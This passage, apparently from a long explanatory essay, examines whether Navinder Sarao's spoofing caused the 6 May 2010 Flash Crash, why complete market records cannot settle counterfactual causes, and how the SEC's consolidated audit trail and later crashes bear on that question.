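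The result for those levels is also statistically significant only if the sample includes 6 May. The paper suggests that other causes drove the price down that day while Sarao's program happened to be running, so the correlation could be mistaken for an effect of the program.

In a second model, trades, imbalances and prices could influence one another, as in Hendershott's model. In that model, a sudden addition of 2,400 sell orders moved the price by no more than about 0.02 basis points over the next two minutes.

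### How much do the regressions rule out?

Comparing 0.0135 with 500 understates the predicted effect of Sarao's orders, because 0.0135 covers only five seconds and the orders stayed in the book for 143 minutes. The equation predicts the same push in every five-second interval that the imbalance lasts, and 143 minutes contains about 1,700 of them. For his 3,000 to 3,600 contracts, the pushes add up to about 30 basis points, or 0.3%. On this reading, the layering could account for about a twelfth of the 3.61% slide. It would explain almost none of the steep fall, even if the orders had stayed in the book until 2:45.

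The same calculation complicates an argument against Hendershott. Craig Pirrong, a finance professor at the University of Houston, put one of Hendershott's estimates at about a seventh of a tick in a blog article that the forum user stwh (2015) reposted in *A Matter of Magnitudes*. He thought estimates this small undermined the CFTC's case, according to the Center for Financial Stability's *“Streetwise Professor” Craig Pirrong Provides Further Analysis on the Nav Sarao Charges*.

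A seventh of a tick every five seconds for 143 minutes adds up to more than 5%, which is more than the price fell in that time. Most of those small movements must have reversed, or they reflected other people's selling as well as Sarao's orders. A small five-second effect does not show that the total effect was small, but it would be wrong to add up the effects as though they all lasted.

A more serious problem is that these are averages over 34 days, only one of which was 6 May. Traders may ignore a block of sell orders several ticks away when there are plenty of buyers, but the same block might frighten them when buyers are scarce. Measuring imbalance as a ratio, which takes some account of how thin the book is, gave almost the same results. But a single coefficient still mostly describes ordinary trading.

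Sarao's orders might instead have contributed to the crash by pushing other firms' programs past a fixed limit. Suppose a firm's program stops buying when sell orders reach twice the number of buy orders. If the ratio was exactly 2 and Sarao supplied a quarter of the sell orders, the ratio would have been 1.5 without him, and the program would have kept buying. Such an event might happen once and be very costly, yet barely change an average over 34 days.

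Aldrich and his co-authors accept that if programs were looking for signals deep in the order book and those signals helped drive other traders away, "such a mechanism cannot be disproven ex-post". They did not have the programs' rules. It is also hard to compare the market with and without Sarao's orders on the afternoon of 6 May, because the orders were there continuously for more than two hours and had gone before the steep fall.

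The evidence still counts against a large role for him. The timing looks wrong for a direct effect, the estimated effects are small, and similar imbalances occurred without a crash. A large role remains possible only if programs behaved in ways that nobody has shown.

Another argument, which did not depend on the size of the effect, was that Sarao could not have foreseen the crash even if he was a but-for cause, meaning that it would not have happened without him. He had used the same technique on many days without any comparable result. This mattered legally because US sentencing guidelines count the financial harm that a defendant could reasonably have foreseen.

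### The explanation they preferred

To show how unsettled markets and the large sell order could together produce a crash, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin built a simulation.

The model has three traders. Two are high-frequency traders. If the price has dropped by at least two ticks over the last two steps, they sell to every buyer at the best price, then post new orders a tick lower. They do the reverse when the price rises. The third trader represents everyone else and places orders and trades at random. Each run represents about 17 minutes, and a price range of 5% within about a minute counts as a crash, whether the price rises or falls.

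The study ran each version 100 times, varying how often the third trader got to act. It then repeated the runs with more selling to imitate the large sell order.

| Chance that the third trader acts | Crashes, balanced trading | Crashes, extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | 11 | 22 |
| 60% | 45 | 54 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
| 10% | 80 | 92 |

In the simulation, crashes become more common as ordinary traders withdraw, and extra selling makes them more likely still. That agrees with the official report, but it is weak evidence for the report's account, because the high-frequency traders' rule almost guarantees that they will chase the price once it starts moving. At 50%, more than half the 17-minute runs end in a crash without any extra selling, far more often than in a real market.

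The simulation also provides no evidence about Sarao's role in the crash. Its traders react to recent prices and ignore orders deeper in the book, so layering could not affect them, even if it affected real trading programs.

### Late trade reports

Comparing the feeds revealed a fault that earlier studies had missed. Firms that trade shares away from the exchanges report those trades through facilities run with FINRA, and such trades made up 18% of SPY's volume that day. From 2:42:45, some of the reports arrived late, so the public feed jumped between current prices and old, higher ones as the market fell.

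Under the rules of the time, firms had to mark a report as late only after 90 seconds. The delay grew steadily until 2:46:18, when it reached an estimated 90 seconds and the marks appeared. For about three and a half minutes, anyone watching the feed could have mistaken an old price for a current one.

On 6 May, SPY's reported prices differed by more than 50 cents in 878 quarter-second intervals, all after the delays began. None of the other days checked had more than one such interval.

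They suggest that the conflicting prices might have led trading programs to withdraw. Alternatively, firms may have fallen behind on their reports because trading was so fast. The fault can't have started the steep fall, which had begun more than a minute and a half earlier according to the official timeline. It could have made the fall worse only if trading programs relied on this feed, and the authors did not know which feeds the programs used.

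The finding also makes it less certain that the CME's five-second pause stopped the fall. According to the paper, the market kept falling after E-mini trading resumed and turned upwards only about 15 seconds later, when the late reports briefly stopped. The pause may have given firms time to catch up with their reports, or the two events may have had little to do with each other.

Links between the markets took longer to recover. Before the pause, SPY orders on Nasdaq had reacted to E-mini price changes within seven or eight milliseconds. Afterwards, the authors could find no such reaction until about 2:55. For roughly three minutes, SPY cost more than the E-mini, sometimes by five index points or more, a gap that arbitrageurs would normally close. The authors guess that many arbitrageurs had reached their trading limits after buying futures and selling shares throughout the fall.

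### The plea and the sentence

In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The spoofing count could not have covered the day of the crash, 6 May 2010, because the specific ban on spoofing took effect only in July 2011. The CFTC had sued him over that day under older rules against manipulation.

He settled that lawsuit too. According to the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016), he admitted the allegations in the complaint and agreed that he had successfully manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May. The court ordered him to give up $12.9 million in gains and pay a penalty of twice that amount, and permanently banned him from trading, according to the agency's *Release Number 7486-16* (2016). In January 2020 a federal judge in Chicago sentenced him to the roughly four months he had already served in a British prison and a year of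 home detention.

His admissions establish that he placed orders he meant to cancel and moved the price by doing so, but not how far he moved it or whether the market would have crashed without him. The finding about the crash was that his orders contributed to an imbalance in the order book, which even those who disagreed with his critics hardly disputed. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief*, he also agreed not to deny the allegations in public, so his silence since then is not evidence either way. Because he pleaded guilty, the government never had to defend Hendershott's estimates at a trial.

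## Why can a complete record leave the cause open?

Whether Sarao's orders mattered depends on what other firms' programs would have done if he had not placed them. The CME's messages don't contain the answer, and neither would a fuller log of the same afternoon. This problem affects any claim about what caused the crash, for these reasons:

1. A record of the market holds what each trader and each program did.
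2. To name a cause is to claim something about what would have happened without it.
3. What would have happened depends on how each program would have responded to prices and orders that it never received.
4. The record holds each program's responses only to the prices and orders that it did receive.

Two markets could therefore leave identical records even though a particular order caused the crash in one and made no difference in the other.

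Even with every message from an exchange, an investigator can reliably work out only the first few milliseconds of what would have happened without the large seller. Someone could deny that naming a cause involves any such claim, and say that explaining the crash only means tracing it, trade by trade, down to the low, especially since an exchange's matching rules are fixed and public. Those rules would let the investigator delete the large seller's orders and work out which of the remaining orders would have traded, but the result is reliable only until another program would have reacted to the changed prices. On 6 May, orders for SPY on Nasdaq reacted to E-mini trades in Chicago within about eight milliseconds, and the steep fall lasted more than 30,000 times as long. After the first few milliseconds, the remaining messages are responses to a market that included the large seller.

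### Two programs with the same record

Suppose the price of a contract falls from 100 to 95 in four minutes while a large seller is active. One firm does most of the buying, and investigators don't know which of two rules its program follows.

- Rule A: buy 100 contracts each minute as long as the price is above 98.
- Rule B: buy 100 contracts each minute until the price has fallen twice in a row, then stop.

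| Minute | Recorded price | Rule A | Rule B | Price without the large seller | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Buys | Buys | 100 | Buys | Buys |
| 2 | 99 | Buys | Buys | 99.50 | Buys | Buys |
| 3 | 98 | Stops | Stops | 99 | Buys | Stops |
| 4 | 95 | Stays out | Stays out | 99 under A, 95 under B | Buys | Stays out |

Given the recorded prices, both rules produce the same orders at the same moments. Without the large seller, the price would have slipped more gently. If the firm used rule A, it would have kept buying and held the price at 99, so the large seller was a but-for cause of the fall. If the firm used rule B, it would have left anyway, and the price would still have dropped to 95. More precise timestamps would not show which rule the firm used.

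Records of other days might distinguish rule A from rule B. If the price slipped twice in a row one day but stayed above 98, the firm's orders that day would separate the two, provided it was running the same program. But other rules would still fit both days, such as one that works like A when the order book is full and like B when it is nearly empty. Each extra day eliminates some possible rules, but few days could show how programs behave in an order book as empty as the E-mini's was just before the pause.

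The large seller's program is a partial exception, because the agencies published its rule, which set its target at 9% of the previous minute's volume. If that volume had been half as large, the target would have been too. Nobody has published such rules for the programs that bought from it.

### Orders that nobody sent

Message data includes orders that traders withdrew, but not orders they would normally have sent and did not send on 6 May. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) cites two studies arguing that traders refrain from placing orders in a crisis. This leaves gaps in the order book, and the price can jump across them.

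It is also hard to say whose orders were missing. Bayraktar and Munk point out that most liquidity now comes from firms that have no formal duty to quote prices and can leave the market at once. Investigators therefore have no list of expected buyers to check against the log.

Investigators may know that a type of order has stopped without knowing why. After the pause, SPY orders on Nasdaq no longer followed the E-mini. Arbitrageurs may have reached their limits, but Aldrich and colleagues also suggest that heavy message traffic may have disrupted communication between the markets, or that firms may have chosen not to trade across them. The same orders would be missing from the record in all three cases, but the remedies would differ, since faster networks would not help a firm that had reached its limit.

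### An event that happened once

An engineer can rerun a faulty program or, at some expense, the training of an AI model, but nobody can rerun the trading of 6 May. Reruns matter because a cause may only make a crash more likely. At one setting of the 2016 simulation, extra selling doubled the number of crashes. If the real market behaved like that, about half the crashes that followed a large sale would have happened anyway. We can't tell from the record of a single crash whether it was one of those.

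Aldrich and colleagues also raise the possibility that the market was close to a critical point, where any of millions of actions that day could have started the fall. The usual illustration is a sandpile onto which someone drops grains one at a time. Most grains settle, but eventually one starts a slide. That grain is no different from the others. It determines when the slide begins, but the size depends on how steep the pile has become.

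### Triggers, conditions and but-for causes

The grain is a trigger, an event that sets off a change at a particular moment. The steepness of the pile is a background condition, something already in place that lets the trigger have its effect. Either can be a but-for cause.

In December 2005, shares in the Japanese recruitment agency J-Com plunged within minutes. Bayraktar and Munk attribute the fall to a typing error in an order from Mizuho Securities and a bug in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's systems. The error triggered the fall and the bug was a condition for it, so blaming one doesn't rule out blaming the other.

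Many explanations of the Flash Crash are compatible because some identify a trigger and others identify conditions. The large sell order could have been the trigger and the shortage of buyers a condition. Stub quotes and the division of trading among many exchanges were conditions for the extreme prices in individual shares. VPIN would also have measured a condition if it had worked as its creators claimed.

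Explanations conflict when they imply different outcomes for the same hypothetical case. The agencies' account implies that shares would have fallen less if the E-mini had held steady, while CME Group's claim that the futures market did not cause the crash implies that they would have fallen about as far.

The but-for test also fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose two funds had each been selling 75,000 contracts, and either sale alone would have caused the crash. If we remove one, the crash still happens, so neither sale passes the test, though together they plainly caused it. Something like this may have happened on 6 May, since fundamental sellers other than the large seller were selling at more than eight times their usual rate.

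Aldrich and colleagues consider the large order and the unsettled market enough to explain the crash without Sarao. But his orders were part of that unsettled market, so the explanation might depend partly on them.

According to the same paper, if correcting the public feed turned the market, the CME's pause may have been necessary for that correction but insufficient for the recovery, while the correction was both necessary and sufficient for the recovery. Even then, the pause would still be a but-for cause of the recovery, because the feed would not have been corrected without it. A single recovery also can't establish that anything was necessary or sufficient.

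### Would other evidence settle it?

The argument so far concerns a record of events. Investigators can also compare similar days, examine the programs' code and interview traders.

Comparing two days works best when they differ in only one important way. By 9 August 2011, the orderly day that Aldrich and colleagues used for comparison, the market had changed. New communication links had shortened Nasdaq's fastest reaction times to events in Chicago, firms had to report off-exchange trades within 30 seconds, and the SEC had introduced trading pauses for individual shares. The comparison doesn't show which difference mattered, or whether the market of 2010 would have stayed as orderly.

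Smaller crashes are more common. Bayraktar and Munk cite a count of 18,520 sudden falls and jumps in share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than a second and a half. With that many cases, researchers can check whether some condition makes such moves more frequent. But the fall on 6 May lasted minutes and spread across markets, so it may have worked differently.

Code would be much more useful. An investigator with the program from the invented example could read its rule, or run it on the gentler price path and see whether it kept buying. The record of events lacks this information, so the usefulness of code doesn't refute the argument. Besides a copy of each program, the investigator would need its settings, its holdings and limits at the time, and the data feeds it used. The code also wouldn't contain the decisions people made that afternoon, including whether to switch a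 program back on.

Investigators can interview traders about their decisions, as they did with the firms that withdrew from the market. But a trader's account of what she would have done in other circumstances is a prediction, and she may have reasons to protect her firm.

A trader can be honest and still be wrong about whether her strategy helped cause a crash. In Bayraktar and Munk's model, every trader believes that a crash has no chance of happening, yet under some settings one is certain to happen. The traders don't take into account that their own trades change what others do. If investigators interviewed one of them after a crash, she would sincerely say that nothing in her strategy could have caused it.

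### What a simulated crash can prove

Researchers who can't obtain the real trading programs can write their own and run them in an agent-based model. This is a simulation in which many traders, called agents, each follow a rule, and their orders determine the price. Paddrik and colleagues published one in 2012. According to Paulin and colleagues, it is one of four models that combine fast and slow traders and reproduce the fall and recovery typical of a flash crash. The others are by Hanson, by Vuorenmaa and Wang, and by Jacob Leal and Napoletano.

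Paulin and colleagues based the traders in their model on Paddrik's and added investment funds that borrow money. Each fund's holdings must not exceed an agreed multiple of its own capital. Suppose the limit is five, and a fund holds $500 million of shares, bought with $100 million of its own money and a $400 million loan. If the shares drop 4%, the holdings are worth $480 million, but the fund still owes $400 million, so its own money shrinks to $80 million and the ratio rises to six. To get back to five, the fund must sell $80 million of shares, a sixth of what it holds. These sales lower the share price further, so other funds that hold the same shares may have to sell too.

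The model shows that this mechanism can be enough to spread a flash crash from one asset to another, but not that it did so on 6 May. The authors calibrated the trading part of the model to produce flash crashes, so it is not surprising that one appears. They also acknowledge that agent-based models usually have many adjustable numbers, which are difficult to set from data. A good match with the price chart is weaker evidence when a modeller can adjust more of these numbers.

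The model also leaves out the route that the official report describes, because all trading takes place on one exchange and no futures contract links the assets. The paper calls these choices conservative, since extra links would give distress more ways to spread. It also mentions a model by Torii and colleagues in which a shock spreads through an index future. In simulations, then, a shock can spread through either forced selling or futures trading. The arbitrageurs' trades and interviews are direct evidence for the futures route on 6 May. To find out whether forced selling contributed, investigators would need to know which funds' lenders demanded repayment that afternoon, and when.

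Models also differ on what starts a fall. In the 2016 simulation, crashes become more likely when ordinary traders withdraw. Bayraktar and Munk's model has no explicit liquidity suppliers who could withdraw, and its crashes come from feedback between traders. Those crashes can happen in heavy or light trading, so volume alone would not distinguish the two explanations.

Records other than the price chart can narrow the choice between rival models. Buy orders in the E-mini's book had fallen by more than half before the sell program started, and a model without buy orders can't explain that drop. A simulation becomes evidence about the actual crash when it predicts something beyond the price chart that rival models don't, and investigators then find it in the records.

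### A fully recorded chip

The crash is a poor test of how much an investigator can learn from records, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a test with a known answer by using neuroscientists' methods to analyse a computer chip that engineers understand completely.

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and early video games. Another team had photographed its circuits under a microscope and built a simulation from the wiring. The simulation could output the state of all 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) and the voltage on every wire, and it produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as the chip's behaviour.

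An engineer would explain the chip as a machine that reads an instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next. It adds two numbers with an adder, a circuit built from simpler circuits, which are built from transistors. The study tested whether standard methods would lead to a description like this.

| Analysis | What it found | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, some of which store information | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
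| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that seemed to respond strongly to brightness | The five examples shown had no direct connection with brightness |
| Looking for transistors that switch together | Weak links between pairs, but strong patterns across many transistors | Brains show similar patterns, though the chip's parts interact very simply |
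| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms resembling those of a brain | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switches between reading and writing | They revealed little about how it processes information |

In the regional averages, the strength of the chip's rhythms varied with frequency in a way that researchers often take as a sign of a system near a critical point. According to the study, though, the chip is very hard to describe that way. A similar pattern in market data would therefore be weak evidence that the market was near a critical point, as the sandpile idea holds.

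They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another signal's future. The test correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But in *Pitfall* it failed to detect the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in *Donkey Kong* it indicated a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently. The model that Aldrich and his co-authors used to test Sarao's effect on prices relies on similar predictions from past values. Its results also depend on added assumptions about what can affect what within the same five seconds.

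#### Disabling one transistor at a time

Unlike the investigators of the crash, Jonas and Kording could change one thing and rerun the simulation. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game could still draw its first frame. The simulation did this by forcing the transistor to stay switched on, although they describe it as removing the transistor. A missing transistor might have had a different effect.

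Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. No transistor is dedicated to a game, even if disabling it stops only *Donkey Kong*. Each does a small job, such as helping to add two digits, and a game fails if it needs that job done to start.

The experiments showed which parts of the chip each game depended on, but not how the chip worked. A but-for cause is therefore much less than an explanation. The flash crash would not have happened if the CME's matching program had been switched off at 2:30 p.m., but nobody would say that leaving the program on explains the crash.

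The test covered only a small part of what the chip can do, because the games only had to start. The paper says the results would have meant more if the researchers had controlled the exact code the chip was running. It also warns against generalising from a chip to a brain, partly because a small team designed the chip whereas evolution produced the brain. Like a brain, a market has no single designer, so it may not have clearly separate parts to find.

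### Replies to the chip experiment

Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, agrees that disabling transistors across the whole chip would not reveal how it works. But he describes an experiment Jonas and Kording did not try. A researcher could set the inputs to one transistor and watch its output, then do the same with a few transistors, then with a small circuit such as an adder. Testing each part this way and combining the results with the wiring might produce the description an engineer wants.

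This is a good reply for a chip, where someone already knows which transistors form an adder. Benster admits that it is harder for a brain, because nobody knows what its parts are or whether it is organised in layers like a chip. Being able to probe a system did not help much in a trial described in *Neural system prediction and identification challenge*. Twenty participants received the complete wiring and activity of small simulated networks and could run tests on them. Only one came close to working out what a network did, and that network had seven neurons. The participant got that far by studying the wiring, but the same approach failed on the other networks.

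*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* takes up Jonas and Kording's challenge with a fruit-fly circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks which way the fly is facing. The author worked out the circuit's effective layout, then had a computer search for connection strengths that would make a model behave like the real circuit. This is progress, but researchers already knew what the circuit was for. The result also has the same weakness as a simulated crash, because other connection strengths might produce the same behaviour.

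*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a stricter test of understanding. An investigator should be able to use a description of a system to predict the smallest changes that would turn its behaviour into another chosen behaviour. For the crash, this means identifying the smallest change that would have kept the E-mini's fall to, say, 2%. Slowing the sell program and pausing trading earlier are both candidates, but no one can rerun the crash to test them.

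Firms could still test their own programs as Benster suggests, by feeding them invented prices and recording the orders they send, without showing anyone the code. A single run would be enough to tell rule A from rule B. To predict a crash, however, investigators would have to connect many such programs, because the prices each one receives depend on the orders all the others send.

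## Have fuller records made later crashes easier to explain?

Regulators responded to the crash mainly by seeking better records, not access to the trading programs. (In 2015 the CFTC proposed letting its staff inspect trading firms' source code, but it dropped the plan in 2020.) On 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed the consolidated audit trail (CAT), a single database that would track every order in exchange-listed US shares and options from when a customer placed it until it was traded or cancelled. The SEC (2010) said the database would help with "preparing market reconstructions and understanding causes of unusual market activity", though a record of orders is much better suited to reconstructing events than to explaining them.

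The scattered share records of 2010 were the result of earlier reforms. In 1996 the SEC accused FINRA's predecessor of failing to investigate misconduct by its members, and the settlement required it to build an audit trail. A case against the New York Stock Exchange in 1999 led to a second audit trail, and one against four options exchanges in 2000 led to a third. Each audit trail was a reasonable response to a failure in one part of the market, but the three differed in content and format.

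### What the CAT records

The SEC's final rule, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), requires brokers and exchanges to report each order's arrival, each time a firm passes it on, any change or cancellation, and any trade. Each report includes the time, the firms involved, the order's terms and a code for the customer. If the order trades, the report also gives the price and size, and whether the broker was acting for itself or for a customer.

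Joining these reports is the hard part. Suppose an investor asks broker A to buy 500 shares. Broker A passes the order to firm B, which sends 300 shares of it to an exchange, where they trade. The investor then cancels the other 200. The labels in this table are invented.

| Event | Who reports it | Labels in the report |
|---|---|---|
| The order for 500 arrives | Broker A | A17 |
| A passes it to B | Broker A | A17, sent as R1 |
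| B receives it | Firm B | R1, filed as B88 |
| B sends 300 to the exchange | Firm B | B88, sent as R2 |
| 300 shares trade | The exchange | R2 |
| The investor cancels 200 | A and B | A17 and B88 |

Each report shares a label with the next, so the database operator can follow the chain and give the whole order a single number. If firm B mistakenly files R1 as R7, the chain breaks. The database will then show two separate orders, one sent by A with no recipient and one received by B with no sender.

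The SEC first wanted every order to carry one identifier from start to finish and firms to report in real time. After the industry objected, it settled for linking the reports afterwards and let firms send them by 8 a.m. the next trading day. The delay hardly matters for reconstructing a crash, but it prevents regulators from using the CAT to watch one as it happens.

If the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) had existed in May 2010, the SEC's staff could have started with much of the data they spent that summer assembling. The database would have included orders at prices worse than the best bid and offer, as well as orders that internalisers filled, and each customer would have had the same code at every broker it used.

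Inaccurate clocks would still have been a problem. The plan the SEC approved in 2016 allowed a broker's clock to be up to 50 milliseconds off official time, much longer than SPY orders had taken to react to trading in Chicago.

### What it leaves out

The CAT's largest omission is futures. Although it was created in response to the Flash Crash, it covers only shares and options, so it would not contain the large sell order or any of Sarao's orders, which were all for futures.

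An investigator studying a similar crash today would have to combine the CAT with the CME's message data, and the two share no customer code. The SEC recognized in its 2010 proposal that S&P 500 futures, options and funds were closely related products that traded in different places.

The CAT also has smaller gaps. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a review of the whole system, the agency no longer requires the CAT to link the public feed of prices and quotes to the orders. Investigators can make that link themselves, but the link wouldn't show which feed a firm's program was using. The agency has also relaxed some requirements for spoken dealing on exchange floors and for certain requests for quotes.

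### Fourteen years to build

The exchanges and FINRA had to build the CAT together. They missed their first deadline, in November 2017, and later ones, as Clayton, Redfearn and Kimmel acknowledged in *Update On The Consolidated Audit Trail*. In 2019 the SEC proposed limiting how much of the cost they could recover from brokers if they missed four further deadlines, the last at the end of 2022. The exchanges and FINRA reported that the system was complete on 15 July 2024, more than fourteen years after the crash.

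The CAT also cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC estimated that building it would cost $37.5 million to $65 million. By the end of 2022 the exchanges and FINRA had spent $518 million, and it still wasn't finished, according to Judge Brasher (2025), in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*.

The growth in running costs is easier to understand, because the CAT took in far more data than planned. The 2016 plan was for 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, but the CAT received 154 trillion in 2024. Options quotes alone rose from 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The first budget for 2025 was $248 million, compared with an estimate of $55.8 million a year. Costs were therefore more than four times the estimate, but the data was over ten times what was planned, so each record cost less than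 expected. After the SEC relaxed some requirements, the 2026 budget fell to about $156 million.

### Who pays, and whose names are in it

In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let exchanges pass their entire share of the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, a trade group, challenged the plan. In July 2025 a federal appeals court in Atlanta struck it down because the SEC hadn't justified letting exchanges pass on their whole share or updated its 2016 cost estimates. The court did not decide whether the CAT was lawful.

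In March 2026 the SEC replaced the plan with a two-year arrangement that splits the cost of each transaction evenly among the exchange or other self-regulator, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker (FindKnowDo, *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). The same two challengers went back to the court, and Berry and Coleman's *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supported them on behalf of the institute, a libertarian research organization.

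A separate lawsuit, begun in 2024, challenges the database on constitutional grounds. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, the campaign group behind it, argues in *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026) that the CAT unlawfully collects private financial data on a mass scale. The case has barely moved because the SEC persuaded the judge to suspend it while the agency reviewed the system. In July 2026 the SEC asked for another six months.

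The SEC has removed much of the personal information from the records. In 2020 it stopped requiring individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers, and in February 2025 it stopped requiring Americans' names, addresses and birth years. An order in January 2026 made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the customer details they already held. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades across brokers, but they have to ask the broker who the customer is.

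This weakens the privacy objection but doesn't remove it, since the government can still find out who made a trade. It also brings back a milder form of one of the delays of 2010, because an investigator who wants to ask a customer why it was selling must first get its name from a broker. Brokers should be able to supply a dozen names quickly, but thousands might take longer.

The CAT's survival was in doubt for a while. *Project 2025*, a conservative policy programme that current SEC chairman Paul Atkins contributed to, called for abolishing it, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. In April 2026 the SEC asked for public comments on almost every part of the system. One question, quoted in Katten's *The CAT’s Ninth Life*, was whether to "eliminate the CAT in favor of developing a different audit trail".

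On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail. It would scrap the 2012 rule and have brokers and exchanges report "substantially the same information" to the agency or a contractor, according to the SEC (2026). Congress would provide the money, but Katten's *Letting the CAT in* points out that the SEC recovers its funding through fees on the exchanges and FINRA, which would probably pass them on to brokers and investors. The proposal was open for comment for 60 days after publication. In August 2026, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* had reported that any change was unlikely before late 2027.

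### Three later disturbances

The next three events show what investigators achieved with records of differing quality, but none tests the CAT directly. Two took place in markets the CAT doesn't cover, US government bonds and European shares. The other was in US shares, but five years before the CAT began operating.

#### US Treasury bonds, 15 October 2014

On this day the price of US government bonds jumped and fell back within twelve minutes. A bond's yield, the yearly return to someone who buys at the current price, falls when the price rises. The yield on ten-year bonds dropped by 0.16 percentage points after 9:33 a.m. and regained most of that by 9:45. Weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30, but no news in those twelve minutes seemed large enough to explain the move.

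Staff from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the SEC and the CFTC published a joint report in July 2015. They had the CME's records of bond futures trades and records from the main electronic platforms where dealers and fast trading firms trade the bonds themselves. Both sets of records identified the firms involved. But there was no comparable record of dealers' trades with their customers, which were a large part of the market.

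The staff found no single cause for the jump. The number of waiting orders had been shrinking beforehand, and trading then surged. Firms using fast programs to trade with their own money did more than half of that trading. Self-trading, in which the same firm is both buyer and seller, had also increased. This can happen when two of a firm's programs trade with each other by accident. The staff couldn't tell from the records how much it had affected prices.

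The gap in the records makes this result hard to interpret. A large customer might have set off the jump by buying through several dealers, and investigators would have seen only the dealers' own trades. Since July 2017 brokers have had to report their Treasury trades to FINRA, which fills part of the gap, but these reports cover only completed trades.

#### US shares, 24 August 2015

Chinese shares had already fallen more than 8% when New York opened that Monday, and the Dow lost almost 1,100 points within minutes. The pauses that regulators introduced after the Flash Crash halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Some exchange-traded funds sold for far less than the value of the shares they held.

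The SEC had better records of share orders than in 2010 because it now had MIDAS, a system that collects the exchanges' own data feeds as well as the public ones. This let staff see the orders behind the best prices. However, the feeds do not identify customers or show an order's path from one firm to the next.

About four months later, SEC staff published a research note that mostly described the morning's trading. People broadly agreed about the sequence of events. A flood of sell orders arrived at the opening, and many shares on the New York Stock Exchange started trading late. Firms that quoted prices for funds therefore couldn't tell what the funds' holdings were worth. Trading pauses then made arbitrage between the funds and the shares they held harder.

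Agreement on the sequence of events did not settle how much each one mattered. BlackRock, the largest manager of exchange-traded funds, published an account that October emphasising late openings, uncoordinated pauses and investors' use of market orders. Its account is plausible, but BlackRock had an obvious interest in blaming the market's rules rather than the design of the funds. Testing the account would require knowing how the funds would have traded that morning without the pauses.

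#### European shares, 2 May 2022

Share prices across Europe suddenly dropped on the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. Stockholm's main index fell by as much as 8% before recovering most of the loss. By the next day the American bank Citigroup had said that one of its traders had made a mistake entering a transaction.

Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, set out the details in May 2024, when they fined the bank a total of £61.6 million. The trader, in London, had meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. He typed 58 million into the box for units instead of the box for value, which created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it gradually over the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the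 order.

Nobody seriously disputes that the order started the fall. The regulators criticised the bank because no control rejected the whole order and because the trader could dismiss a long list of warnings without reading them all.

### Better records or a simpler cause?

| Event | Main records | Who held them | First full official account | Was a cause agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US futures and shares, 6 May 2010 | Every E-mini message; share trades and best quotes; scattered order records | The CME, exchanges and brokers | Almost 5 months | No |
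| US Treasury bonds, 15 October 2014 | Futures trades and platform trades, with firms identified | The CME, trading platforms and dealers | 9 months | No single cause found |
| US shares, 24 August 2015 | Exchange order feeds, trades and quotes, without customers' identities | The SEC and the exchanges | 4 months | The sequence, but not the weight of each cause |
| European shares, 2 May 2022 | The bank's own order records, and the exchanges' records | Citigroup and several exchanges | 2 years; the bank admitted the error by the next day | Yes, for what started the fall |

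Agreement on the cause came quickest for a crash whose decisive evidence was inside one bank, which could compare the order its trader had entered with the one he had meant to enter. That agreement did not depend on a better record of the whole market. Tracing the J-Com plunge of 2005 to a typing error did not require a consolidated audit trail either.

The size of the sale doesn't explain the difference from 2010. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, while the large seller on 6 May had sold about $1.9 billion of E-minis when the price reached its low. The two sums are fairly close, although the markets differed greatly in depth.

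An order sent by mistake is easier to blame for a crash because we can compare it with the order that was intended. Without the error, Citigroup would have sold $58 million of shares, and hardly anyone thinks that would have moved Stockholm's index by 8%. The large seller in 2010 did what it intended, so we have to choose whether to compare its sale with no sale, a slower sale or the same sale on a calmer day, and the answer can depend on which we choose.

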